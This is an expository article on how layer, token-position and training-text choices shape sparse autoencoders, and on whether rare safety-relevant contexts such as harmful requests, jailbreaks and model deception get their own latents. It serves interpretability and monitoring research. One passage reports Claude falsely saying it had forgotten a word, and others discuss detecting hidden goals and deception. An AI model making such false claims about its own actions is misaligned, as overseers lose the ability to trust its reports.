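# Choosing layers, token positions and prompts for training sparse autoencoders, and checking that rare safety-relevant contexts are covered

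## How a sparse autoencoder gets its training data

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into pieces a person can interpret. The activity consists of long lists of numbers, and each number tends to respond to several unrelated things. An SAE rewrites each list as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Many of these directions have a recognisable meaning. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) found one for apostrophes and another for legal terms and court cases.

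Safety researchers also want the dictionary to include directions for rarer things, such as requests for help with a crime or deception by the model itself. Whether it does depends a good deal on the training data, because an SAE learns only from the activity that someone chose to record from one layer of the model, at certain positions in certain texts.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of a few thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, has 36 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each layer has an attention block, which carries information from earlier tokens to the current one, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms each token's vector on its own. Both add their output to a running sum called the residual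 stream, and every later layer takes its input from that sum.

Researchers usually record a layer at one of three sites: the attention output, the MLP output or the residual stream. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, explains that the residual stream holds what all the layers so far have accumulated, while the other two sites isolate the contribution of one component. An activation is the vector at one layer and one site for one token, so a sentence of twelve tokens yields twelve activations at each site of each layer.

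### The autoencoder and its loss

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a large open collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, an activation $x$ goes through two steps:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder multiplies $x$ by a matrix, adds an offset and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets most of the results to zero. Its output $f(x)$ has one entry for each latent, a learned unit of the SAE, and the entry gives that latent's strength on the token. The decoder multiplies each strength by the latent's direction (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$) and sums the results to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The number of latents, called the dictionary width, is usually many times the length of $x$. Lieberum and colleagues use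 "feature" only for a concept that the model itself represents, which a latent may or may not capture. Many papers use "feature" for both the concept and the latent.

Training adjusts the matrices, the offsets and any thresholds inside $\sigma$ to make the following loss small on average:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_0$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is $\lambda$ times the number of latents active on the token, which pushes the SAE to describe each activation with few latents. Cunningham and colleagues penalised the sum of the latents' strengths instead of the count, and a later family, TopK SAEs, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest strengths. All these versions trade accuracy against sparsity.

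Three numbers describe the outcome of the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the reconstruction error divided by the error of always predicting the mean activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting the mean. The third is the share of dead latents, which never become active on a large sample. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) counts a latent as dead if it stays inactive for 10 million tokens. This convention can mislabel latents that respond to rare contexts. If a context occurred once in 50 million tokens on average, and occurrences were independent, a latent that responded perfectly to it would still be inactive through about four in five stretches of 10 million tokens and would look dead during each of them.

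### One prompt through the pipeline

The first step is to format the text. A common procedure tokenises a corpus and cuts it into chunks of fixed length, as *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) did to train SAEs on two small Qwen3 models. Suppose a web corpus contains a forum page with the question "How do I open a locked car without the key?" The question can fall anywhere in a chunk, with other text from the page in front of it. Attention mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones, so that text affects the question's activations. If somebody typed the same question into a chat window, the model would process it between markers that open and close the user's turn, and its activations would be different.

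Next, the language model runs over the chunk with its weights frozen, and the pipeline copies the vectors at the chosen layer and site. It drops some positions, mainly those of special tokens such as the marker at the start of a text. It then shuffles the remaining activations in a buffer with activations from other texts, because a batch of neighbouring tokens from one page would contain near-repeats. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled in buckets of about a million activations. They guessed that a perfect shuffle would not improve results much, but did not check this systematically.

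The next step is to normalise the activations. Lieberum and colleagues divided all activations from a site by one fixed number so that their mean squared length became 1. Raw lengths can differ by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites, so without this step a value of $\lambda$ that suited one layer would be far too strict or too lax at another.

Finally, the optimiser takes the activations in batches and updates the SAE after each batch. The main recipe in *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) trains an SAE on the residual stream of Qwen3-8B at layer 18. The SAE has 65,536 latents, with an average of 80 active per token. Training uses 244,140 batches of 2,048 activations, about 500 million in all, computed on text from FineWeb, a large collection of filtered web pages. If the locked-car question were in that sample, it would contribute a dozen or so of these activations, with no label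 showing that they came from a question, a forum or anything to do with cars.

Early SAEs were trained on far less data. Cunningham and colleagues ran small models such as Pythia-70M over the Pile, a public corpus of mostly web text, and saved the activations at one layer. They trained each SAE on 5 to 50 million of these vectors in one to three passes, which took less than an hour on a single graphics card. Their method worked best on the residual stream. At MLP sites many latents died, and in one dictionary with twice as many latents as the MLP had neurons, fewer than half might be active often enough for automatic interpretation. By 2024 the SAEs in *Gemma Scope* were training on 4 to 16 billion tokens each. Storing 8 billion activations from one site and layer of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 took about 100 tebibytes, which is one reason other teams generate activations on the fly and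 discard them after use.

The kind of text changed much less than the amount. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen team's release of SAEs for seven of its models, took its activations from in-house pretraining data, the general text a language model first learns from. The *Gemma Scope* SAEs also used pretraining-style text, except for one set for a chat model.

### From three choices to one distribution

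The layer and site, the rule for keeping token positions, and the prompt distribution (the mixture of texts, with their shares and formatting) together determine a single probability distribution $P$ over activation vectors. A sample $x$ from $P$ is the activation, at the chosen layer and site, of a token drawn at random from the positions that the rule keeps in the texts. Training minimises the expected loss under $P$. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) write the objective in this form in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. The corpus affects the SAE only through $P$, and changing any of the three choices changes $P$.

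The choice of model is separate from the choice of text, though the two are easy to confuse. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEs for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, which developers have trained further to answer users in a chat. The activations used to train the SAEs came from these chat models processing FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational web pages.

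Shares under $P$ are also measured in tokens rather than prompts, so a short context has a smaller share than the fraction of prompts containing it would suggest. If every conversation is 1,000 tokens long and one in a thousand contains a 20-token harmful request, those requests supply one activation in 50,000.

Now divide everything in the training distribution into kinds of context, such as recipes, Python code or requests for help with burglary. Let $\pi_c$ be the share of activations that come from context $c$, and $L_c$ the average loss on them. The expected loss is then

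$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\,[\mathcal{L}(x)] = \sum_c \pi_c\, L_c$$

This holds for any division into non-overlapping kinds, with no assumptions about the model. Suppose adding one latent would lower $L_c$ by $\Delta_c$, after including the penalty $\lambda$ for each token on which the latent is active. If the latent is active only in context $c$, the total loss falls by $\pi_c \Delta_c$, which is the context's share times the loss removed there.

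Suppose recipes make up 1% of the tokens and requests for help with burglary make up 0.001%. A latent that removes 0.1 units of loss per recipe token lowers the average loss by 0.001, while one that removes a full unit per burglary token lowers it by only 0.00001. The recipe latent therefore reduces the average loss a hundred times more, although it removes only a tenth as much loss from each token it applies to. When the number of latents is limited, the training objective favors refining the description of recipes first.

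Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, turn this reasoning into a model of how SAEs grow. They treat training as allocating a fixed number of latents among features, where feature $i$ occurs on a fraction $p_i$ of activations. In the simplest case, a feature adds 1 to the loss each time it occurs without a latent and $\lambda$ each time it occurs with one. Giving feature $i$ a latent therefore lowers the average loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$, so the loss is lowest when $N$ latents cover the $N$ most frequent features. The model assumes that each latent serves one feature and that different features lie at right angles, and Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real SAEs violate both assumptions. Still, its prediction fits the results that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) report in *Scaling Monosemanticity*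 for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, where concepts acquired latents roughly in order of their frequency.

Even a very wide dictionary may miss rare features, and Michaud and colleagues describe one way this could happen. Some features vary continuously over several dimensions, like positions on a circle, and an SAE can keep lowering its loss by devoting more and more latents to such a feature, each covering a small part of it. In a simulation with one very common feature of this kind, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features. They leave open whether real SAEs behave this way, and in some of their toy experiments adding latents soon stopped helping.

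A very rare feature may be missing from the sample altogether. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) gives the probability that a feature of frequency $p$ is absent from $U$ independent activations as $(1-p)^U$. For a feature that occurs on one token in 100 million, this probability is about 61% with 50 million activations and under 1% with 500 million. More passes over the same set cannot add a missing feature. Koriagin and colleagues offer the formula as motivation and not as a guarantee, since activations from the same document are correlated. This correlation probably makes absence more likely for features tied to rare subjects, whose occurrences tend to cluster in a few documents.

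A small $\pi_c$ makes training less likely to dedicate a latent to the context, but it doesn't necessarily make $L_c$ large. $L_c$ depends on the whole dictionary, and latents learned from common text are also active in rare contexts.

### Safety-relevant contexts and three senses of coverage

A context is safety-relevant here if someone checking a model for dangerous behaviour would want to know that the model is in it. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) list several among the problems they hope SAEs will help with: jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse), deceptive planning and the pursuit of hidden goals. A model's recognition that it is being tested also counts, because a test is worthless if the model behaves well only when tested.

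Web text contains few of these contexts. It has a great deal about crime, but few requests for an assistant's help in committing one. Web pages mostly record people deceiving each other, whereas deception by the model occurs in text the model produces. Test scenarios for language models make up very little of the web. This gap can also affect how latents are interpreted after training. Templeton and colleagues warn that the example texts they used to interpret latents lack the dialogue format of Claude's fine-tuning data, and so may not clearly show latents related to that format.

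An SAE can "cover" such a context in three senses. Training-set coverage is how often activations from the context appear in the SAE's training data. Latent coverage is whether the SAE has latents that respond specifically to the concept. Reconstruction coverage is how well the SAE reconstructs activations from the context, compared with activations from ordinary text.

If an SAE is trained only on web pages, its training data contains almost no harmful chat requests. When someone who plainly means to steal a car types the earlier locked-car question into a chat, the SAE may still reconstruct the activation well, because latents for cars, locks, theft and questions can together account for most of it. But the SAE may have no latent that is active on harmful requests in general and inactive elsewhere, which a monitoring tool would need. FVU would not reveal that this latent is missing.

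Ghosh and colleagues measured a related gap by comparing SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million activations of Gemma-2-2B. The model predicted text almost as well from the reconstructions of an SAE trained on 5 million activations as from those of the reference SAE, but only 2% of the smaller-sample SAE's latents had a close one-to-one match in the reference. With 50 million activations, 29% did. Some of the mismatch has causes other than the data, since earlier work they cite found substantially different latents even between SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points. Still, the result is a good reason not to infer latent coverage from reconstruction coverage.

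Failing to find a latent for a concept is also weak evidence about the training data. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that the search may fail for other reasons, such as the layer or site, the constraints built into the dictionary, or the encoding procedure. A more specialised latent can also take over part of a broader concept, which is called absorption. The broad latent then stays inactive on tokens where the model does represent the concept.

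## Claude 3 Sonnet: how common a concept must be to get its own latent

In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues published the first measurement of latent coverage in a production-scale language model. They studied Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model, whose exact size the company did not disclose. Eight months earlier the same Anthropic group had trained SAEs on a one-layer model, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a large one.

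### One layer and three dictionary widths

The team recorded activations from the residual stream halfway through the model. Vectors there have fewer dimensions than those inside the MLP, so an SAE takes less compute to train and run. The residual stream also adds up the outputs of all earlier layers, so it should help with features that a model spreads across several layers (cross-layer superposition). The team chose the middle of the model because they expected to find abstract concepts there. A concept that Claude computes only in later layers would therefore be missing from these SAEs, whatever text they were trained on.

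The text resembled parts of Claude's pretraining data. It included no images and none of the human-assistant dialogues Anthropic had used to fine-tune Claude, but the activations came from the fine-tuned model.

The three SAEs had roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance (an FVU of 0.35 or less). They differed sharply in how many latents were dead over a sample of 10 million tokens.

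| Latents | Dead | Alive (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

Going from 4 to 34 million latents made the dictionary eight times wider but increased the number of working latents only about 4.3 times. *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, considered it satisfactory if about 10% of latents stayed inactive over 100,000 tokens. That sample is a hundred times shorter than the one used for Claude, so a working latent is much more likely to stay inactive throughout it. The 65% inactive in the largest Claude SAE is therefore worse than comparing the percentages suggests. Templeton and colleagues expected better training procedures to reduce the share of inactive latents.

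### The completeness test

To find out whether a concept had its own latent, the team gave Claude a short prompt naming it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded the five latents most active on the final token. Claude 3 Sonnet then wrote an explanation of what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether any explanation identified the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing the latent responds to. An explanation that described mid-20th-century physicists and "especially" Feynman would just pass, while one that mentioned him only as an example of such a physicist would fail.

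The paper gives an example of the evidence available to the human judge by listing the five most active latents on the last word of "The Golden Gate Bridge" in the 34-million SAE. One latent responds to the bridge itself and would pass. The others respond to the word "bridge" in several languages, to phrases containing "Golden Gate", to "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and to the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu. Even without the first latent, the other four would have considerably narrowed down what the text referred to.

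The test can err in both directions. A latent counts as missing if it ranks sixth on the final token or has a poor explanation, but a latent for only part of a concept counts as a success.

Wider SAEs had latents for more concepts, but even the largest SAE's coverage was incomplete. Claude could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, yet the team found latents in that SAE for only about 60% of the boroughs.

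They then studied what determines whether a concept gets a latent. They took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories, which were chemical elements, cities, animals, and foods (fruits and vegetables). Each concept had a one-word name with few other common meanings, and the names ranged from very common to very rare. They estimated each concept's frequency by counting how often its name appeared, with a space on either side, in a stand-in for the SAE training data. This count is rough because it includes the verb "lead" along with the metal, and it must miss names followed by a comma or a full stop.

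Elements that appeared often in the text almost always had a latent, while those that appeared rarely or never had none. The other categories showed the same pattern, with a similar cut-off frequency in each. Wider SAEs had latents for rarer concepts.

### The threshold, and a concept seen once in a billion tokens

Let $N$ be the number of alive latents and $f$ the frequency of a concept in the training data. Templeton and colleagues found that the chance of a latent passed 50% at a frequency slightly below

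$$f = \frac{1}{N}$$

in all three SAEs. When they plotted the chance of a latent against $f$ multiplied by $N$, the three curves nearly coincided, forming a single S-shape on a logarithmic scale. So the chance depends mainly on the product $fN$. It is near zero when the product is far below 1 and near one when the product is far above it.

With 12 million alive latents, $1/N$ is about 83 occurrences per billion tokens. A word that appears somewhat less often than that has an even chance of having its own latent. For a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, $fN$ is 0.012. Raising it to 1 would take about a billion alive latents, 83 times as many as the largest SAE had.

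The extra latents would also need more training data, in proportion to $N$ if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of a concept to learn it. Training compute is proportional to the number of latents times the amount of data, so it would rise by a factor of about 83 squared, or roughly 7,000, if the share of dead latents stayed the same. This fits the team's view that they were probably "orders of magnitude short" of all the features in Claude. They thought finding every feature in every layer by this method would take much more compute than training Claude had.

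Some of the 65% of latents that counted as dead may be working latents for concepts too rare to appear in the sample. There are probably not very many of these, because latents also tend to respond weakly to related material. The Golden Gate Bridge latent, for instance, is weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. In any case, a sample of 10 million tokens is too small to count a billion alive latents.

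### What later work says about frequency

There is now theoretical support for the general claim that wider SAEs pick up rarer concepts. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that a model builds each activation from a few feature directions out of a large fixed set, and that the strengths of those directions can be recovered from the activation. They prove that wider SAEs recover more of the set, starting with the directions most common in the SAE's training data. The result requires a suitable L0 and that any two features sometimes occur apart, although the paper extends it to hierarchies in which a narrow feature never occurs without a broader one.

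The theory predicts that wider SAEs learn most of the features that narrower ones learn. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. In SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents, about 70% of the latents had a match in every wider SAE.

They also trained SAEs on five different bodies of text, and any two of these SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their latents. Some of the difference comes from the random starting point rather than the text. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that in Pythia-160M, a small open language model, many latents that only one training run found were active more often than the latents that all runs shared. A second run evidently can miss a latent even if it is often active.

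This fits poorly with a simple frequency rule, though the conflict may be smaller than it looks. A latent's activity is not the same as how often a concept appears, since an SAE can divide common material among latents in many ways. The expected pattern is clearer in synthetic data, where researchers know the true features. *Position* (2025), which argues that interpretability research should prioritize consistent features, reports that separate runs agreed more often on frequent features than on rare ones. The relationship was weak in dictionaries of 80 to 160 latents and strong in one of 10,000.

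Image models offer another check, because people have labelled the concepts in many photographs. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched latents to such labels and found signs that the quality of the match depends on how common the concept is. For birds with purple underparts, a rare label, none of the four images retrieved through the matched latent showed the attribute. As a control, the paper also tested an untrained SAE and found that its matching scores still rose with dictionary width, presumably because a larger dictionary offers more chance matches. This problem affects the completeness test on Claude less, because that test examined five latents per concept at every width, but an untrained SAE would still have been a good baseline.

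The exact form of the threshold is less certain than the ordering. Templeton and colleagues speculated that this form reflects Zipf's law, under which the $n$th most common item has a frequency proportional to $1/n$. If an SAE with $N$ alive latents covers the $N$ most common concepts, the rarest of them has a frequency proportional to $1/N$, which matches the threshold. But if frequencies fell more slowly, say as $1/n^{0.74}$, the threshold would also fall more slowly as $N$ grows.

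Michaud and colleagues measured how often latents were active in two SAEs from *Gemma Scope*. Between the 100th and the 10,000th most active latent, frequency fell as a power of rank, with an exponent of 0.74 in one SAE and 0.57 in the other, compared with 1 under Zipf's law. If concepts followed the same curves, 83 times as many latents would lower the frequency a concept needs to get its own latent by a factor of only 12 to 26, and an SAE would need well over a billion latents to give one to a concept seen once in a billion tokens. However, Michaud and colleagues warn that absorption and other effects can make latent activity a distorted measure of how common features are.

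The rule also treats every alive latent as equally useful. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) gives a counterexample from a synthetic benchmark, where one method left only two latents dead but recovered the true features less accurately than a competing method. Merely reviving the dead latents in the 34-million SAE might therefore raise $N$ without adding many concepts.

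### From single words to dangerous contexts

The threshold is hard to use for choosing a dictionary wide enough to cover a dangerous context, because you must first estimate how often that context occurs in the training text. The test used elements and vegetables because a text search can find them, but no such search can find a model misleading its user. The frequency of the word "deception" is a poor substitute.

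Counting tokens in the context instead of words gives very different answers. In the earlier example of conversations, harmful requests supply one activation in 50,000, which is far above the threshold even for the 1-million SAE. An SAE trained on those conversations still might not have a latent for harmful requests, because the requests would cover many subjects and the latent would have to respond to something they have in common. None of the four categories tests whether the rule holds for such concepts.

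The SAE's training text was very similar to Claude's pretraining text, so a word that was rare in the SAE's text was usually rare in Claude's too. Templeton and colleagues say they cannot tell which frequency matters. A rare element may lack a latent because it appeared too seldom in the SAE's training text, in which case adding text about it could help. Or Claude may never have formed a separate direction for the element, in which case no amount of extra SAE data would produce a latent. Separating the two explanations requires holding the model fixed while changing the SAE's text, as later work on refusals did.

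The boroughs show that Claude can know about something for which the SAE has no dedicated latent. But as with the locked-car request, other latents may together represent it. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state would together be enough to identify New York City. This makes monitoring harder, because somebody has to know in advance which combination to watch for.

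*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique published soon after the paper, examines how likely an SAE is to find a feature that is important for safety. It takes the 22 latents from the 1-million SAE in the paper's appendix of safety-relevant latents and looks for counterparts among those listed from the 34-million SAE. Only 7 had one, and those without a match included latents for phishing attacks and for steps in building a nuclear weapon.

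The tally is weak evidence that the wider SAE had lost these concepts. The appendix listed only a selection of latents, and a commenter on the critique estimated an 80% chance of finding at least some of the missing counterparts with access to the full dictionary. The matching also involved judgement. For example, the critique's author found no counterpart for a latent about betrayal, although the list for the 34-million-latent SAE includes one for people who reveal their true goals after a triggering event. The 70% persistence that Peng and colleagues measured is also evidence against such a loss, but their dictionaries were hundreds of times smaller and their matching covered all kinds of latents. The critique is right that the paper gives no success rate for safety concepts chosen in advance. The paper's closest equivalent to a list chosen in advance is the London boroughs, and about 40%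 of them had no latent.

### Can abstract discussion stand in for real cases?

Despite this, Templeton and colleagues found many latents related to safety, including ones for biological weapons, scam emails, backdoors in code and people who bide their time until they are strong enough to act. This did not surprise them, because pretraining text is full of stories about betrayal, flatterers and killer robots. The passages that most strongly activate the biding-time latent are mostly about people planning revenge, and they don't show whether it would also activate if Claude were biding its time.

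The team saw two reasons for optimism about such cases. First, latents trained only on text also responded to images. The Golden Gate Bridge latent was active on pictures of the bridge, and the latent for backdoors in code was active on pictures of hidden cameras. Second, many latents responded both to discussion of a concept and to examples of it. A latent for security vulnerabilities, for instance, was active on both vulnerable code and prose about vulnerabilities. The team therefore hoped that an SAE whose training text contains abstract discussion of a danger would also respond to real instances of it. If so, it would matter much less that real instances are rare in web text.

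The image result is the stronger of the two, because the SAE was trained without any image activations. The SAE probably generalises to images because Claude uses similar directions for a picture of a bridge and a sentence about one, so the same latents respond to both. The same should hold for dangerous behaviour only if Claude represents its own deception in much the same way as deception in a story, which safety researchers would want to find out.

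The code example supports the argument less well than it seems. Text similar to pretraining data contains plenty of real code, much of it faulty, so the SAE had very likely trained on concrete vulnerabilities as well as on discussion of them. Some other code latents generalized only to similar languages, responding to Python syntax and to Java but not to more distant languages such as Haskell.

Better evidence comes from the dialogue format, which was absent from the SAE's training text. One latent was active on a wide range of prompts in this format, and in ordinary text it responded to scripts, interviews and mentions of assistants. When the researchers set it to −2 times its maximum activation and asked Claude who it was, Claude answered that it was a person who was there to help.

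They also gave Claude a request, in the dialogue format, for instructions to make methamphetamine, and calculated which latents contributed most to the word "cannot" in its reply. The largest contribution came from a general latent for harm, which in ordinary text responded to drugs, credit-card theft, slurs and violence. So a latent learned without any chat data can contribute to a refusal. But this result doesn't establish that the latent could serve as a detector for harmful requests. It also responds to descriptions of crime, and one prompt isn't enough to measure how well it would separate someone asking for a recipe from someone discussing a news story.

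In another case, Claude itself made a false statement. The researchers asked it to forget a word, and it said it had, although it has no means of doing so. A latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the reply. When the researchers raised the latent's strength to twice its usual maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. This example is encouraging, but the researchers found the latent by searching those active on a prompt they already knew would produce a falsehood.

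None of these examples includes a failure rate. Templeton and colleagues checked that strong activity in a few latents went with the right concept, but had more trouble measuring how reliably a latent becomes active when its concept is present, because it is hard to generate an unbiased set of texts about an abstract concept and a latent's true meaning may be narrower than its explanation. For the Golden Gate Bridge, they tried the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article in several languages, and the bridge latent had the highest average activity of any latent in every language. They offered no comparable check for treachery or deception. They called their observations on generalisation very preliminary, warned against inferring too much from them, and said that they had not shown any latent to be useful for safety.

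They also wanted future SAEs to train on data closer to the dialogues used in fine-tuning. A commenter on the 2024 critique advised anyone who cares about a particular feature to train on many texts that exhibit it. The commenter cited an SAE trained only on chess data, whose latents all concerned chess. But this example has the same weakness as the frequency test on Claude, because the language model had also been fine-tuned on chess, so the model's data and the SAE's data changed together.

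## The refusal direction: web text against chat data

The work on Claude did not settle whether rare concepts lacked latents because of the text used to train the SAE or the text used to train Claude. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) kept the language model fixed and changed only the SAE's training text. They tested the SAEs on refusal, in which a chat model turns down a harmful request.

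### A direction known in advance

The test relies on an earlier finding by Arditi and colleagues that refusal in chat models depends largely on one direction in activation space. Moving activations along it changes whether the model refuses. Kissane and colleagues computed this refusal direction from 64 pairs of instructions, each with one harmful and one harmless member. They recorded the activation at the last position of each prompt, where the model has read the whole request and is about to start its reply. Then they subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one:

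$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Averaging removes much of what is particular to each request, such as whether it concerns explosives or stolen credit cards.

To see how much of $r$ an SAE preserves, they replaced every activation with its reconstruction and took the same difference. The decoder's offset cancels, which leaves

$$\hat{r} = W_{\text{dec}}\,(\bar{f}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{f}_{\text{harmless}})$$

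The reconstructed direction is therefore a weighted sum of latent directions. Each latent's weight is its average strength on the harmful requests minus its average strength on the harmless ones. If the SAE has a latent specifically for harmful requests, a few terms of the sum should be enough to approximate the direction.

Kissane and colleagues compared $r$ and $\hat{r}$ by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. They also used the relative squared error $\|r-\hat{r}\|^2/\|r\|^2$, which also penalises errors in length.

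Here, unlike in the completeness test on Claude, the model certainly has the refusal direction. The direction comes from labelled prompts without any SAE, and it affects the model's behaviour, so if an SAE fails to reproduce it, the problem is in the SAE.

### Same model, different text

The team trained two SAEs on the residual stream of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat at layer 13 of 24, where their earlier work had found an effective refusal direction. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents and were trained on 400 million tokens with identical settings. One used the Pile and the other used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations between people and various language models.

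They put both datasets into Qwen's chat format, formatting each Pile text as a user message. Both SAEs therefore trained on control tokens, the markers that end the user's turn and start the assistant's.

The team first ran the usual checks on 20 random texts of 2,048 tokens from each dataset. "Loss recovered" in the table below measures how well the model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation. It is 100% if the model predicts as well as it does with the original activation, and 0% if it predicts as badly as it does with the activation set to zero.

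| SAE trained on | Tested on | L0 | Variance explained | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | LMSYS | 57 | 81.2% | 96.2% |
| Pile | LMSYS | 75 | 75.4% | 95.1% |
| LMSYS | Pile | 71 | 74.2% | 93.7% |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 80.8% | 97.1% |

Each SAE does somewhat better on its own kind of text. On chats, the Pile SAE explains about 6 points less variance than the LMSYS SAE and uses 18 more latents per token, but the loss recovered differs by only about one point. Someone with only these numbers would probably conclude that the Pile SAE is a little worse on chats but good enough to use.

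### What the refusal test found

The gap was much larger on the refusal test. The LMSYS SAE reconstructed the refusal direction with clearly higher cosine similarity to the true direction and lower relative error, even though it used fewer latents per token on chats.

Kissane and colleagues then measured how many latents are needed to describe the direction. They ranked each SAE's latents by the size of their weights in $\hat{r}$, kept the top $k$, and fitted new coefficients to bring their weighted sum as close as possible to $r$. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 latents to beat a single latent from the LMSYS SAE.

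They also searched a sample of about 4 million tokens from LMSYS for the text that most strongly activated the top three latents of each SAE. A positive weight means the latent is more active on harmful requests.

| SAE | Weight | What the latent responds to |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | 1.55 | Control tokens at the end of a harmful request, before a refusal |
| LMSYS | 0.92 | The same, often where the request is sexual |
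| LMSYS | −0.79 | Control tokens at the end of a harmless instruction |
| Pile | 1.18 | Control tokens, often at the end of an assistant's reply |
| Pile | 0.99 | Line breaks and sometimes control tokens, often in text about chemistry |
| Pile | −0.84 | Control tokens at the end of a harmless instruction |

The team described these interpretations as shallow and possibly flawed. Still, the LMSYS latents explain the refusal direction simply, with two for harmful requests and one for harmless ones. The Pile SAE has a similar latent for harmless instructions but no clear counterpart to the two for harmful requests.

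A different Pile latent had the direction closest to $r$. It responded to harmful subjects in general, often on or near words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", whereas the best LMSYS latent was mostly active on the control tokens after the request. The LMSYS latent also had a stronger effect on the model's refusals.

It makes sense for a refusal latent to be active on control tokens, which come after the request and before the reply. A word such as "bomb" can appear in a history question, so the model has to process the whole request before it can judge it, and the control tokens are a natural place to represent that judgement. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) also found that the activity of refusal latents peaked on the control tokens at the end of the prompt, in the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. A pipeline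 that discards these tokens would lose the activations that matter most for learning such latents.

Yeo and colleagues also identified separate latents for particular kinds of harm. Suppressing these reduced the refusal latents' activity by about half in both models, while suppressing random latents reduced it by 5% and 19%. In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (2025), for example, a latent for infectious disease triggered a refusal on a prompt about a laboratory experiment. Strengthening that latent made the model cite worries about creating a dangerous pathogen. The general harm latent in the Pile SAE may play a similar role. If so, it would be useful for finding out why a model refuses, but less useful for detecting that it is about to refuse.

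### Why the Pile SAE had no such latent

Kissane and colleagues suspect that harmful instructions are too rare in the Pile for the SAE to dedicate one of its 32,768 latents to them, which is the argument about $\pi_c \Delta_c$ from the first section.

Invented figures illustrate how much the frequencies could differ. Suppose an exchange in the chat data averages 250 tokens, five control tokens follow each request, and one request in 100 is harmful. Then one token in 5,000 is a control token following a harmful request. If a wrapped Pile text averages 1,000 tokens, also with five control tokens, and one text in 10,000 reads like a harmful request, the figure is one token in 2 million. The threshold found on Claude, $1/N$, would be about one in 33,000 for an SAE of this width, between the two frequencies.

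The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of harmful requests. Chat data has more of them than the Pile, but it also has more control tokens and real replies, and any of these could have helped. The Pile SAE's latent for harmless instructions suggests that this SAE was trained on enough control tokens to learn about the format. Training another SAE on LMSYS without its harmful conversations would test more directly whether the harmful requests mattered.

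To test whether replies were necessary, the team trained an SAE on the LMSYS instructions alone, about 100 million tokens. It still reconstructed the refusal direction better than the Pile SAE, which was trained on four times as much data. This fits how they computed the direction, using only activations from before the reply. Leaving out replies could matter much more for behaviour that appears during a reply, such as a model misleading its user.

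### Chat text or chat model?

Fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse reliably, so the SAE might need activations from the chat model. To check, the team trained two more SAEs on the base model, the version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B before chat fine-tuning, using the same two sets of tokens, chat format and settings. They then tested all four SAEs on the chat model's refusal direction.

The SAE trained on the base model with LMSYS text reconstructed the refusal direction better than the one trained on the chat model with Pile text, and one of its latents was closer to the direction than any in the other SAE. For this task, the text mattered more than the model. The ordinary measures did not show this, since the two base-model SAEs explained almost the same share of variance when each was tested on the kind of text it was trained on (80.1% for LMSYS and 79.3% for the Pile).

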